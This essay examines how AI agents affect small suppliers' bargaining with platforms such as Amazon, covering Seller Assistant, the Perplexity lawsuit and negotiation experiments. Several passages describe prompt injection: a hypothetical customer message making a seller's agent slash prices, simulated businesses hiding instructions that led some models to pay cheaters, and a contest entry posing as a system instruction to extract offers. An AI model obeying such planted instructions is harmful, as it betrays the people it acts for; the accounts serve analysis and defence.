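A small penalty from the platform would be enough to cancel what a hotel gains by charging less on its own site. Suppose a hotel sells 1,000 nights a year through a platform at €100 each and pays a 15% commission. If it offers rooms for €92 on its own site and 100 of those nights move there, it earns €7 more on each, or €700 in total. If each night booked through the platform contributes €60 after the commission and the cost of the room, losing 12 of the remaining 900 nights, or little more than 1%, cancels the gain.

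The stable commissions are weak evidence for the floor rule in the dispute about outside options. Platforms hardly lowered their fees when hotels' alternatives improved, which fits the rule. But most small hotels pay a posted commission and never bargain over it, so they had no negotiation in which to use the better alternative. Their gain came from the guests they moved to their own websites.

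## Who decides which agents may work on a platform

A hotel can undercut Booking.com using only its own website, but a seller that wants software to act for it on Amazon's marketplace needs Amazon's cooperation, because the software has to read stock and sales data from Amazon's systems and enter changes in them. Amazon can grant that access, limit it or refuse it. The evidence on how Amazon decides covers agents that help sellers run their shops or help customers buy. Evidence on how a marketplace's design affects agents comes from a simulation of restaurants and building contractors. None of these agents negotiates a platform's fees.

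Developers of outside software have long had official access through a data connection described in Amazon's *Selling Partner API Documentation*. An agent can also use the website as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. In September 2026, Amazon added another means of access.

### Claude inside Seller Central

On September 23, Amazon released a plugin that connects a seller's account to two AI assistants, its own Amazon Quick and Anthropic's Claude. Until then, sellers mostly managed their accounts through the Seller Central website. *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that connecting takes about a minute. The assistant can then read the seller's listings, stock, sales analytics and performance figures, and it can change prices and update listings. Sellers choose which data the assistant may see, and they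 approve each action.

The plugin gives these assistants the abilities of Seller Assistant, the AI tool built into Amazon's Seller Central. Westmoreland (2026), the Amazon vice president responsible for sellers, describes the tool's new "workflows" in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*. The workflows watch stock levels, competitors' prices and account warnings around the clock, even when the seller is logged out. The seller sets limits for each one, and Amazon keeps a record of what it does.

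The seller already controls everything on these lists. Neither Westmoreland nor Wheatley mentions fees or contract terms among the things an assistant can change. The assistant acts in the account as the seller could in Seller Central, where sellers cannot change Amazon's commission.

An assistant can help the seller adapt to Amazon's fees but can't negotiate them. When fulfilment fees rise by an average of $0.19 in January, a seller who pays a 15% commission must charge about $0.22 more per item to earn the same amount. Software can make that change to a thousand listings in minutes.

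Sellers also carry the risk. In *【亞馬遜AI】後台開放Claude 賣家免登入就操盤*, the Taiwanese e-commerce consultant 張 (2026) reports the plugin's conditions as given in an industry guide. Data sent to Claude leaves Amazon's control, and Amazon takes no responsibility for what happens to it. Sellers are responsible for everything the agent does, including actions they didn't start, and withdrawing permission doesn't undo past actions.

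She warns that a badly set workflow could follow a rival into a price war. Suppose two makers of similar lamps each have a cost of 60, a 15% commission and a fulfilment fee of 11.5, so each loses money below a price of about 84. If their workflows take turns undercutting each other by 1%, with one cut an hour, the price falls from 100 to 84.3 in 17 hours.

### The rules for everyone else's agents

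Outside agents have to follow Amazon's Agent Policy, which became part of the seller contract on March 4, 2026. According to Amazon's notice, agents must identify themselves as automated and stop using Amazon's services if the company asks them to. EcommerceBytes reports that sellers learned of the change on February 17, 15 days in advance, and that the policy covers ordinary automated software as well as AI.

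The same update restricts the use of Amazon's materials and services to develop AI. Depending on how Amazon interprets this restriction, it could stop a software company from training an agent on the combined records of thousands of sellers. The company would need those records to match the experience of a large buyer.

Few sellers can risk ignoring the policy. Suppose a lamp maker earns 2,500 a month on Amazon and finds an unapproved agent that would add 100 a month. The agent isn't worth using if it raises the monthly chance of a one-month suspension by more than 4 percentage points, or of a three-month suspension by more than 1.3 points.

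### Perplexity's victory in court

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the assistant breached Amazon's terms by entering password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The main law at issue, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

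On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and temporarily barred the assistant. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she reasoned that a customer's permission is not enough if the website prohibits the agent. If that view had prevailed, a platform could probably have used computer-crime law against any outside agent that sellers let into their accounts.

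On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It was the first appeals court to consider how this law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that, on the facts of this case, the user accesses the website and the AI tool does not, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The ruling covers only the temporary ban, not the whole lawsuit.

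The opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes an assistant that works in the customer's own browser, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for moving around the site. But a seller's agent that checks prices all night would more likely run on a software company's computers, using the seller's login, and a court might not see that as the seller's own access. Even if the agent breaks no computer law, using it can still break the seller's contract with Amazon.

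Amazon called Perplexity's assistant "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Perplexity argued that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Civil-liberties groups also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

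Perplexity's point about ads is plausible, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable lamp has no reason to click on a sponsored one. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* lists Amazon's advertising, direct relationship with shoppers and control of data among the things that outside agents threaten. Amazon is less strict about its own agents on other retailers' sites. According to Futurism, its Buy for Me service can look for branded goods elsewhere on the web.

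### Meta's agent meets a block

The ruling limits what Amazon can do in court, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to allow agents on its site. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, from shopping there. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had first asked Meta to stop the agent from using the site, and Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

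Amazon had taken a milder step a year earlier. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) describes how Amazon added AI companies' bots to a public file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The file is only a request, which bots can ignore.

The security argument has merit because a seller's account controls prices and contains customers' orders. A prompt injection in a customer's message could make a poorly secured agent cut every price to one dollar, leaving Amazon to deal with the cancelled orders and complaints. Such an incident is harder to trace if the agent hides that it is an agent, so the requirement that agents identify themselves seems reasonable.

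But Amazon lets account data flow to Claude, outside its own control, as long as the seller accepts the risk, so it evidently considers that risk manageable. It could publish its security requirements and admit every agent that meets them, instead of deciding case by case.

Wheatley suggests that Amazon's large investment in Anthropic, whose models also power Seller Assistant, helps explain why Amazon welcomed Claude. The different jobs of Claude and Muse may explain it equally well. Muse shops for customers and could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, while a seller's assistant may well lead the seller to advertise more. Amazon has promised to connect other assistants to seller accounts. If it admits one from a company in which it has no stake, the investment will seem less important.

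### Whose interests the assistant serves

Seller Assistant is free, and Amazon earns money from many of the decisions the tool advises on, including pricing. Suppose the lamp costs 60 to make, the commission is 15%, the fulfilment fee is 11.5 and a lower price brings in more buyers.

| Price | Lamps sold a month | Maker's profit | Amazon's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 240 | 2,220 | 3,420 |
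| 100 | 200 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| 105 | 160 | 2,840 | 2,520 |

The maker does best at a price of 105 and Amazon at 95. Amazon takes its share of the price without paying for the lamp, so extra sales are worth more to it than to the maker. Shoppers also prefer 95, so advice to cut the price could look like ordinary good service.

Advertising creates a similar conflict. At $1.20 a click, with one click in ten leading to a sale, each sale through an ad costs the maker $12, while the maker earns $13.50 before ad costs on a lamp priced at $100. If ads lead to 40 sales that would not have happened otherwise, the maker gains $60. If 10 of the 40 buyers would have bought the lamp anyway, the maker ends up $75 worse off than without the ads, but Amazon still collects $480 for the ads and $450 in commission on the 30 extra sales. Good advice therefore depends on how many buyers would have come without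 the ads, and Amazon is much better placed to know that than the maker is.

Amazon's *Seller Assistant* describes the tool as an expert in advertising strategy. In one of Amazon's examples, a seller asks how a product is doing, and the assistant spots a sign of competition and links it to an opportunity to advertise or cross-promote.

Amazon's main evidence that the tool helps sellers is that they accept its recommendations more than 90% of the time. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, notes that Amazon doesn't explain how it arrived at its usage figures. Even an accurate acceptance rate wouldn't show whether the advice is biased, because sellers can't see what they would have earned without it. Similarly, employees with the weaker agent in Anthropic's office market rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. A better test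 would give the advice to a random half of the sellers who ask for it and compare the two groups' profits after fees and advertising.

One of the Amazon price checks that the Bundeskartellamt prohibited in Germany also showed sellers a suggested price when a competitor was cheaper, regardless of the seller's costs. That system is older than Seller Assistant and doesn't prove anything about it, but it shows that Amazon's price advice can conflict with a seller's interests.

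Amazon would not want to push too far. In the example, it earns 420 more a month in commission at a price of 95, but loses 3,000 a month if the maker gives up. But if shoppers would buy a similar lamp from another seller, Amazon would lose little. So sellers of easily replaced goods have the most reason to check the assistant's advice.

### The minimum price as a disclosure

To avoid a price war, the lamp's maker might set its workflow never to go below 85. Amazon knows its fees, so it can work out that the maker would still accept about 61 per lamp. In the earlier example, estimating the maker's cost that closely required a two-month sale and a refused promotion. Seller Assistant also stores each seller's pricing patterns, stock cycles and growth goals.

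Other new tools show Amazon what the maker could earn elsewhere. Morton (2026), in *Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart*, reports that US sellers will be able to link their accounts on those platforms and manage all their orders from Seller Central. More than 95% of Amazon's independent sellers already sell through several channels, according to the company, so this could save considerable time. But Amazon, which has long watched what sellers charge in other shops, will also see how much they sell there. If the maker sells 20 lamps a month in a rival store, Amazon will see that through the linked account, along with the sales, traffic and advertising spending behind the maker's profits.

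Connecting an account is voluntary, and sellers can disconnect at any time. Amazon promises not to share the data with other sellers or use it for its retail decisions. That answers the European Commission's old complaint about sellers' data, but the promise doesn't mention using the data to set sellers' fees and advertising prices. An independent agent could keep a seller's minimum price private and send Amazon only the price it has chosen.

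### A marketplace where every trader is an agent

If agents end up doing both the buying and the selling, the marketplace's designer will have even more influence over who wins a sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Each customer and each business has its own agent, and all the businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or contractors.

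A customer might ask for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches the marketplace, questions several restaurants' agents, receives their proposals and pays for one. At first it doesn't know which restaurants can fill the order or at what price, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. The researchers measured how much value the customers got.

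Leading models came close to the best possible result only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

Suppose this means the first of two offers is 10 times as likely to win as the second. Two equally good workshops earn 12.5 per lamp, and customers' agents place 1,000 orders a month. The workshop whose offer arrives first wins about 909 orders and earns 11,364, while the other earns 1,136. Each would pay up to the difference, 10,227 a month, to be first.

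A marketplace that decides which offer arrives first can sell the first position. If it runs an auction in which the winner pays the other workshop's bid, it collects the whole 10,227, or 82% of the two workshops' combined profit. At 30 to 1, it collects 94%. If customers' agents compared the offers properly, equally good workshops would share the orders equally, and neither would pay to be first.

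The designer could reduce the problem by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. Speed and payment would no longer matter, but a better offer would still lose to a worse one about half the time, because an agent might pick the first on the list. An ordinary program that ranks offers by the customer's criteria would do more for good suppliers, but a platform that earns money from advertising has little reason to build one.

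Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents, with tactics ranging from invented awards and false claims of popularity to hidden instructions aimed at the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was manipulated only by the most forceful hidden instructions. Hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Models have improved a lot since 2025, but not all customers will use the best ones.

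Cheating by agents is a good reason to give platforms some control over them. An honest workshop loses sales when a rival's agent cheats, but the workshop can't see the agent's messages or stop them. The platform can, if it can inspect what agents send and expel those that break the rules. In the simulation, any agent could find and contact any other, because the researchers wanted to avoid closed systems. A commercial platform could restrict access, but the power to expel a cheating agent would also let it expel one that steers sellers towards cheaper advertising or a rival store.

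## What an agent can do for a single supplier

Once a platform admits a supplier's agent, the agent can bargain for better terms, check each offer against the supplier's costs, contest charges that look wrong, and find or run other places to sell. Most of the measured results concern bargaining. They come from individuals selling second-hand goods online, simulated sales, and trades between office colleagues. None comes from a small supplier bargaining with a platform or a large retailer.

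### What each job is worth on one lamp

The lamp still costs 60 to make. In the wholesale version, the maker could earn 10 elsewhere and the platform could earn 25 on a rival lamp, which leaves 5 to divide. In the marketplace version, the maker sells at 100 and pays a 15% commission and 11.5 for fulfilment.

| Job | Example | Worth per lamp | Works on posted terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining better | The maker's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 | No |
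| Running other channels | The maker's outside option rises from 10 to 14, at a weight of 0.5 | 2 | Only for lamps sold elsewhere |
| Contesting charges | The platform refunds an overcharge on fulfilment | 3 | Yes |
| Checking offers | The maker refuses an offer that would leave it 4.4 | 5.6, as a loss avoided | Yes |

The maker could raise its outside option by opening a web shop. Suppose that, after leaving the platform, it would sell one lamp through the shop for every three it sells now, and keep 12 on each. Averaged over the lamps it sells now, that adds 4 to the 10 it could already earn in the rival store. Under the weighted rule, the maker gains this 4 multiplied by one minus its bargaining weight, which is 2.8 for a maker with a weight of 0.3. If the outside option only sets a minimum for the maker's earnings, a maker with a weight of 0.5 gains nothing, because it already earns 15,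 but one with a weight of 0.3 still gains 2. Under either rule, makers with less bargaining weight benefit most from a second channel.

A second channel also makes a bargaining agent less useful. Once the outside option is 14, only 1 is left to divide, and raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.2. A workshop that can afford only one of the two should probably start with the channel, unless the platform would punish it for charging less there.

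Checking an offer is simple arithmetic, but the program has to use the right limit. An offer of 74 is higher than the earlier price of 72.5, but if the retailer then deducts 10% for advertising and 3% for damaged goods, the maker receives only 64.4. A program that compares this with the production cost of 60 will accept. If it uses the maker's reservation price of 70 instead, it will refuse, and the maker will earn 10 elsewhere rather than 4.4. Refusing avoids a bad deal but doesn't win the maker more of the surplus, because the maker only gets its outside option.

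The overcharge in the table occurs because the platform has recorded the lamp's box as larger than it is, so it charges 14.5 for fulfilment instead of 11.5. On 200 lamps a month, the maker loses 600, or 22% of its profit. The maker needs no leverage to get this back, because it is only asking the platform to apply the platform's own price list. Wholesale vendors can contest a retailer's deductions for late or incomplete deliveries in the same way.

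Many errors are too small for an owner to chase. If a claim takes half an hour, the owner's time is worth $40 an hour and half of all claims succeed, a claim has to be worth more than $40. With an agent that files claims for $1 each, the threshold drops to $2. Lower costs similarly made it worthwhile for Walmart to negotiate with small suppliers. Some firms already recover fees for marketplace sellers for a share of the money. If the share were a quarter, the lamp's maker would get back $450 of its $600. The platform still decides each claim, though, and can automate refusals just as cheaply.

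### A bargaining agent for second-hand sellers

*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that thousands of individuals have tested on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Alibaba employees built it because sellers there are often away when a buyer writes, and many bargain badly.

The software first works out what price a buyer's message implies, so a request for 20% off an item listed at 100 becomes an offer of 80. A language model then chooses one of seven moves, such as making a counteroffer or holding to the lowest price, after considering what the buyer might do next. If the move needs a price, the software draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum. The model then writes the reply.

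The program also picks a style of persuasion at random. It may joke, warn that the item could sell out soon, or offer extras such as gifts and free shipping. A seller would want to approve those extras in advance, because free shipping can easily cost more than the seller gains by haggling.

Kong and colleagues tested each part separately. The last column shows how far the final price was above the seller's minimum, as a share of the gap between the minimum and the asking price.

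| Version | Talks ending in a sale | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price reading | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With a choice of moves | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With persuasion styles | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| With anticipation of the buyer | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| With all four | 69.3% | 15.4% |

A higher share favours the seller under Kong and colleagues' formula, although they write that it favours the buyer. For an item listed at 100 with a minimum price of 80, the average price would rise from about 81 to 83.

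Reading prices correctly produced nearly all of the improvement on its own, and the other three parts added about one percentage point to the success rate. This is encouraging for small suppliers because price reading is much easier to build and check than persuasion. But even the agent with all four parts gave up about 85% of the gap between the asking price and the minimum.

These results come from another model, GPT-4o, which judged whether each conversation had led to a deal and at what price, and not from live sales. The test also compared the agent with a simpler version of itself and not with the sellers, so it did not measure what may be the main benefit, which is having any program at all to reply when a buyer writes and the seller is asleep.

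Sellers on Xianyu have to tell Alibaba's software their minimum price. This matters less than it would for a seller on Amazon or a wholesale vendor, because Xianyu's buyers are other members of the public.

*FishBargain* only haggles. *FaMA* (2025) describes an assistant for similar marketplaces that helps buyers and sellers at several stages of a sale, which is closer to what a workshop would need to run a second channel.

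### Buying more cheaply

Small suppliers also buy from other firms, and an agent can bargain with those firms on their behalf. Liang and Xu mention Alibaba's Accio, whose agents negotiate prices with suppliers, but report no results for it.

Suppose such an agent cuts the cost of the lamp's parts by 2. On posted terms, the maker keeps the whole 2. If the maker negotiates its wholesale price, the surplus rises from 40 to 42, and its outside option rises from 10 to about 11.3, because it would also earn more in the rival store. With a weight of 0.5, its profit goes from 12.5 to about 14.2, so it keeps 1.7 of the 2. That is more than the gain of 1 from the better bargaining agent, and the platform doesn't have to cooperate. However, some of the money comes from other small firms, such as the workshop that makes the lamp's switches, which now faces an automated buyer too.

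### Can good instructions replace a better model?

A workshop with a weaker model might make up for it by instructing the agent well. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much the instructions matter. They asked each participant to write two strategies for an agent bargaining over a used Toyota, one for selling and one for buying. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test both strategies as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on how much their agents won.

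In a summary of a seminar on the study, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that 73% of the variation in results depended on who had instructed the agents. Those people's measured characteristics, such as personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of their instructions explained 63%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The paper's 2026 abstract calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue its owner's goals "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. The slides of Imas and colleagues describe the effect of better models only as "not much of a difference".

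eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more of the numbers. The company sells simulated buyers, so it has an interest in the idea that instructions matter. By its account, 299 people instructed agents and 304 others bargained in person. About 35% of the deals between people split the $4,000 equally, compared with 14% of those between agents, and the agents' results had 16.5% more variance. Women did worse than men when they sold in person, but their selling agents did better than men's. People were also better at instructing buyers' agents than sellers' agents, which is discouraging for suppliers.

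According to Bronevetsky, weak instructions mostly set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while good ones explained the goals and the negotiating strategy. A workshop still needs a minimum price, but it can enforce it with ordinary software that checks each deal and use the agent's instructions for strategy.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on which strategies work. In its competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The first version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 version covered 182,812, with instructions from 286 people.

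Another model rated the warmth of each set of instructions, meaning how friendly and understanding it told the agent to be. Warm agents reached deals more often, so they earned more points in the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another. In completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use ruthless tactics and struggled to win much because other agents so often walked away. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport and then get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did both well. The overall winner used a method that a small supplier can copy at no cost. Before each negotiation, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would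 walk away.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves. If so, a retailer's agent can be cold to a workshop that depends on the retailer, but the workshop's agent has to keep the retailer interested.

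One successful entry used prompt injection, sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. Keeping the minimum price in separate software protects a supplier from this trick as well as it protects a buyer.

### Experiments in which the model mattered more

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's office market, the quality of the model mattered, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average. The $6 difference was no longer significant after controlling for asking price.

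The adjusted result shows that an aggressive tone added nothing detectable beyond the asking price. The asking price is itself an instruction, so this doesn't necessarily mean that instructions are useless. Higher asking prices could also reflect better goods, so the market results don't establish how much a seller would gain by asking for more. They suggest that an owner should worry about the opening price before the agent's tone.

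Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices traded books through agents. It re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

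Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the instructions varied. Imas and his colleagues compared full strategies that people had tested and revised, whereas the first office market compared styles people had asked for in an interview of under ten minutes. The models also varied, and Anthropic set its strongest against its smallest. A careful strategy may well help more than a small model upgrade but less than a move from the smallest model to the strongest.

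Software can also close some of the gap. *PieArena* found that mid-tier models improved greatly when given a structure meant to help them pursue shared goals with the other side. The best model costs little more per negotiation than a cheap one, so a workshop should normally pay for it and also write good instructions. Instructions matter most to a supplier that can't choose its model, for example because the agent comes with its accounting software.

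Instructions that work well for one agent are hard to copy to another. An owner can tell an agent to bargain as if it were patient, but Liang and Xu found that the best level of patience depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. The channel also matters, since advice about warmth is no use if the other side's system accepts only numbers. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share of a supplier using GPT-5-mini fell from 58% to 49% against a retailer using the same model, while Google's stronger models shifted the split towards the supplier.

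A software company could do this testing once and sell the result to thousands of workshops. But a retailer that meets the same strategy thousands of times will learn how it responds, so the company would have to keep changing the strategy.

Owners may also choose the wrong kind of help. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI that advises, AI that coaches and AI that acts on a person's behalf in bargaining games with 243 people. The kind people preferred did not perform best.

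### Which small firms would buy an agent

An agent has a fixed cost that is the same for small and large firms. Suppose it costs $600 a year plus 15 hours of the owner's time at $40 an hour, or $1,200 in all, and raises negotiated prices by 1%. A workshop that sells $120,000 of goods a year to one retailer would only break even, while a manufacturer with $10 million a year in negotiated sales would gain almost $99,000.

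Many marketplace sellers don't negotiate any of their sales. Most online purchases happen at a fixed price, according to Practical Ecommerce, so a better selling agent might not earn these sellers more. An agent would be useful to them mainly for contesting charges, running other channels and buying materials more cheaply.

It is hard to judge from the available evidence whether small suppliers would pay for an agent. In *Project Deal*, 46% of the employees surveyed said they would pay for a similar one, but they had volunteered for the experiment and worked for an AI company. Few truckers have adopted the agent that phones brokers for them. The thousands of people who tried the Xianyu agent found it on a platform they already used. Small suppliers will probably get their first agents the same way, from a platform whose interests differ from theirs.

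### If both sides buy agents

Agents might cancel each other out. Suppose the maker and the platform trade 1,000 lamps a year, and each lamp they trade yields 5 more in total than their outside options would. Without agents, they split this 5,000 equally. If only one side has an agent, its share rises to 70%. If both do, the split returns to 50%, but each side is 400 a year worse off than without agents because that is what its agent costs.

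| Who has an agent | Maker's gain | Platform's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Only the platform | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Only the maker | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| Both | 2,100 | 2,100 |

Each side earns 600 more by buying an agent, whatever the other side does. So both buy one and end up 400 worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both sides use agents, the platform loses less than the maker because it can spread the cost of its agent over thousands of suppliers. If the platform pays 10 per supplier and the maker pays 400, the platform ends up with 2,490 and the maker with 2,100. The maker should still buy the agent, because it would get only 1,500 without one, but it recovers just 600 of the 1,000 that the platform's agent took from it.

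Extra rounds of haggling add little waste because another round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory, and the strongest models took slightly more rounds than the weakest.

The main reply to this objection is that agents also make new deals possible. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner and agreeing on terms. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that agents on both sides would give consumers and businesses more options.

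For the lamp's maker, these could be orders from small shops. Say a shop wants 10 lamps and the two sides split a gain of $5 on each, so the maker's half is $25. If the owner has to spend two hours finding the shop and agreeing on terms, at $40 an hour, the order would cost more than the maker gains. If an agent can do the same work for $1, the maker gains $24. Seventeen such orders a year would cover the $400 that the agent costs and leave the maker slightly better off than if neither side had an agent.

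The reply is weaker for suppliers as a group. The new orders benefit the group only if shops buy more lamps than before, or lamps that suit the shops better. If a shop would otherwise have bought similar lamps from another workshop, one supplier has gained what the other lost, and both may now be paying for agents.

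## Suppliers negotiating together through a shared agent

Two lamp makers who each buy an agent may only win orders away from each other. If they and other makers shared one agent, they could bargain with the platform as a group. Competition law usually forbids this, though it makes exceptions for some small firms, farmers and freelancers. The closest real cases are landlords who used the same pricing software and publishers that negotiate jointly with AI companies. Neither case involves sellers bargaining with a marketplace over its fees.

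### Countervailing power and the second monopoly

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term countervailing power in 1952. According to Snyder's *Countervailing Power* (2008), he had large buyers in mind, such as a national grocery chain that won discounts from food producers. Small suppliers who organise against a large buyer apply the same idea from the selling side.

Economists disputed it from the start. One objection is that organising the weaker side adds a second monopoly to the first, and shoppers pay for both. Suppose a platform would sell 40 lamps at a price of 100, and one fewer for each 1 it adds to the price. If competing makers supply lamps at their cost of 60, the platform earns the most, 1,600, by charging 100. If the makers jointly set the wholesale price that earns them the most, which is 100, the platform raises its price to 120 and sells 20 lamps. The makers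 then earn 800 and the platform 400, so together they earn 400 less than before, and shoppers pay 20 more for each lamp.

A shared agent that negotiates whole contracts would do shoppers less harm than one that fixes a price per unit. If the two sides agree on the number of lamps as well as the payment, they have no reason to cut sales. They can keep the shop price at 100 and divide the 1,600.

Organising can even increase sales if the platform was buying too little. In the earlier example of four suppliers, the platform did best by offering each of them 70, which left out the fourth because it needed 80. If the four offered their units together for 300, the platform would gain 100 instead of 90 and the suppliers 25 instead of 15. The suppliers could split the 300 by giving three of them 70 each and the fourth 80, then sharing the remaining 10.

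Snyder cites several models in which countervailing power raises consumer prices or makes society worse off, so the benefits may not reach shoppers.

### When a group gets more than its members would alone

A group of suppliers gains when losing all of them would cost the platform more per supplier than losing one. Snyder explains this for buyers who join forces, but the logic also applies to sellers. If one lamp maker leaves, the platform stocks a rival lamp and earns 25. If all the makers in the group leave at once, few rival lamps remain, and the platform might earn only 5 for each lamp lost.

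With a bargaining weight of 0.5 and an outside option of 10, each maker's profit then rises from 12.5 to 22.5, which is 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 10 − 5). The wholesale price increases from 72.5 to 82.5. For a marketplace seller whose lamp sells at 100, the same gain would lower the fee from 27.5 to 17.5.

If outside options only set a floor on each side's share, as some economists argue, each maker's profit rises from 15 to 20. The platform can no longer insist on 25, so the two sides split the 40 equally.

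| Maker's weight | Rule for outside options | Profit alone | Profit as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Weighted | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | Weighted | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | Floor | 15 | 20 |
| 0.3 | Floor | 12 | 12 |

In the last row, a maker with a weight of 0.3 leaves the platform 28 even when it bargains alone. The platform could earn only 25 on a rival lamp, so it loses nothing when that alternative disappears. If the floor rule is right, weak bargainers like this one gain from negotiating together only if the group bargains better than they do.

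Under the weighted rule, negotiating together raises the makers' profits far more than bargaining well does. An agent that raises one maker's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 1 to its profit. Even a perfect agent, with a weight of 1, would win only 15, less than weak bargainers get as a group. Once the makers negotiate together, 25 is left to divide instead of 5, so the same increase in weight adds 5.

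But the group has to be large. Suppose the platform buys from 100 makers and can replace 20 of them with rival lamps that earn it 25 each, but has no replacement for the rest.

| Makers who withdraw | Platform's outside option per lamp | Each member's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 25 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 22.5 |

A group of 20 wins nothing by threatening to leave. A group of 50 wins three quarters of the full gain.

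### Cheaper to organise, still hard to withdraw

Organising many small firms costs a lot. If a trade association takes three hours to sign up each of 1,000 workshops, at $40 an hour, it spends $120,000 before talks begin. An agent that asked the same questions for $1 per owner would cut this to $1,000. It could also hide each owner's minimum price from the others, who are rivals.

Software could help the group decide what to ask for. Members that pay high interest on their loans gain most from being paid sooner, so the agent could ask the platform to let each member choose between faster payment and a slightly lower fee.

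The group also needs a rule for dividing what it wins. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine agents that negotiate licences and payment for authors and artists. They expect these agents to lower transaction costs but also to fail in new ways, including by colluding with each other, and they want institutions to supervise them.

Keeping everyone out during a boycott is harder than signing them up. Once 99 makers have left and the platform has used up its replacements, it cannot replace the last maker's lamp. Under the weighted rule, that maker could get 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 10), or 25, by staying. The others are holding out for 22.5, and each has the same incentive to return.

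Withdrawal also costs money. A maker that sells 200 lamps a month loses 500 a month if it can sell them elsewhere at a profit of 10 each, a modest loss next to the 2,000 a month it would gain from success. But a workshop that can't find other customers quickly loses its whole 2,500 a month and still has to pay wages. The platform would lose 450,000 a month if all 100 makers withdrew, about 0.003% of Amazon's monthly revenue from seller services, so it can wait much longer than they can.

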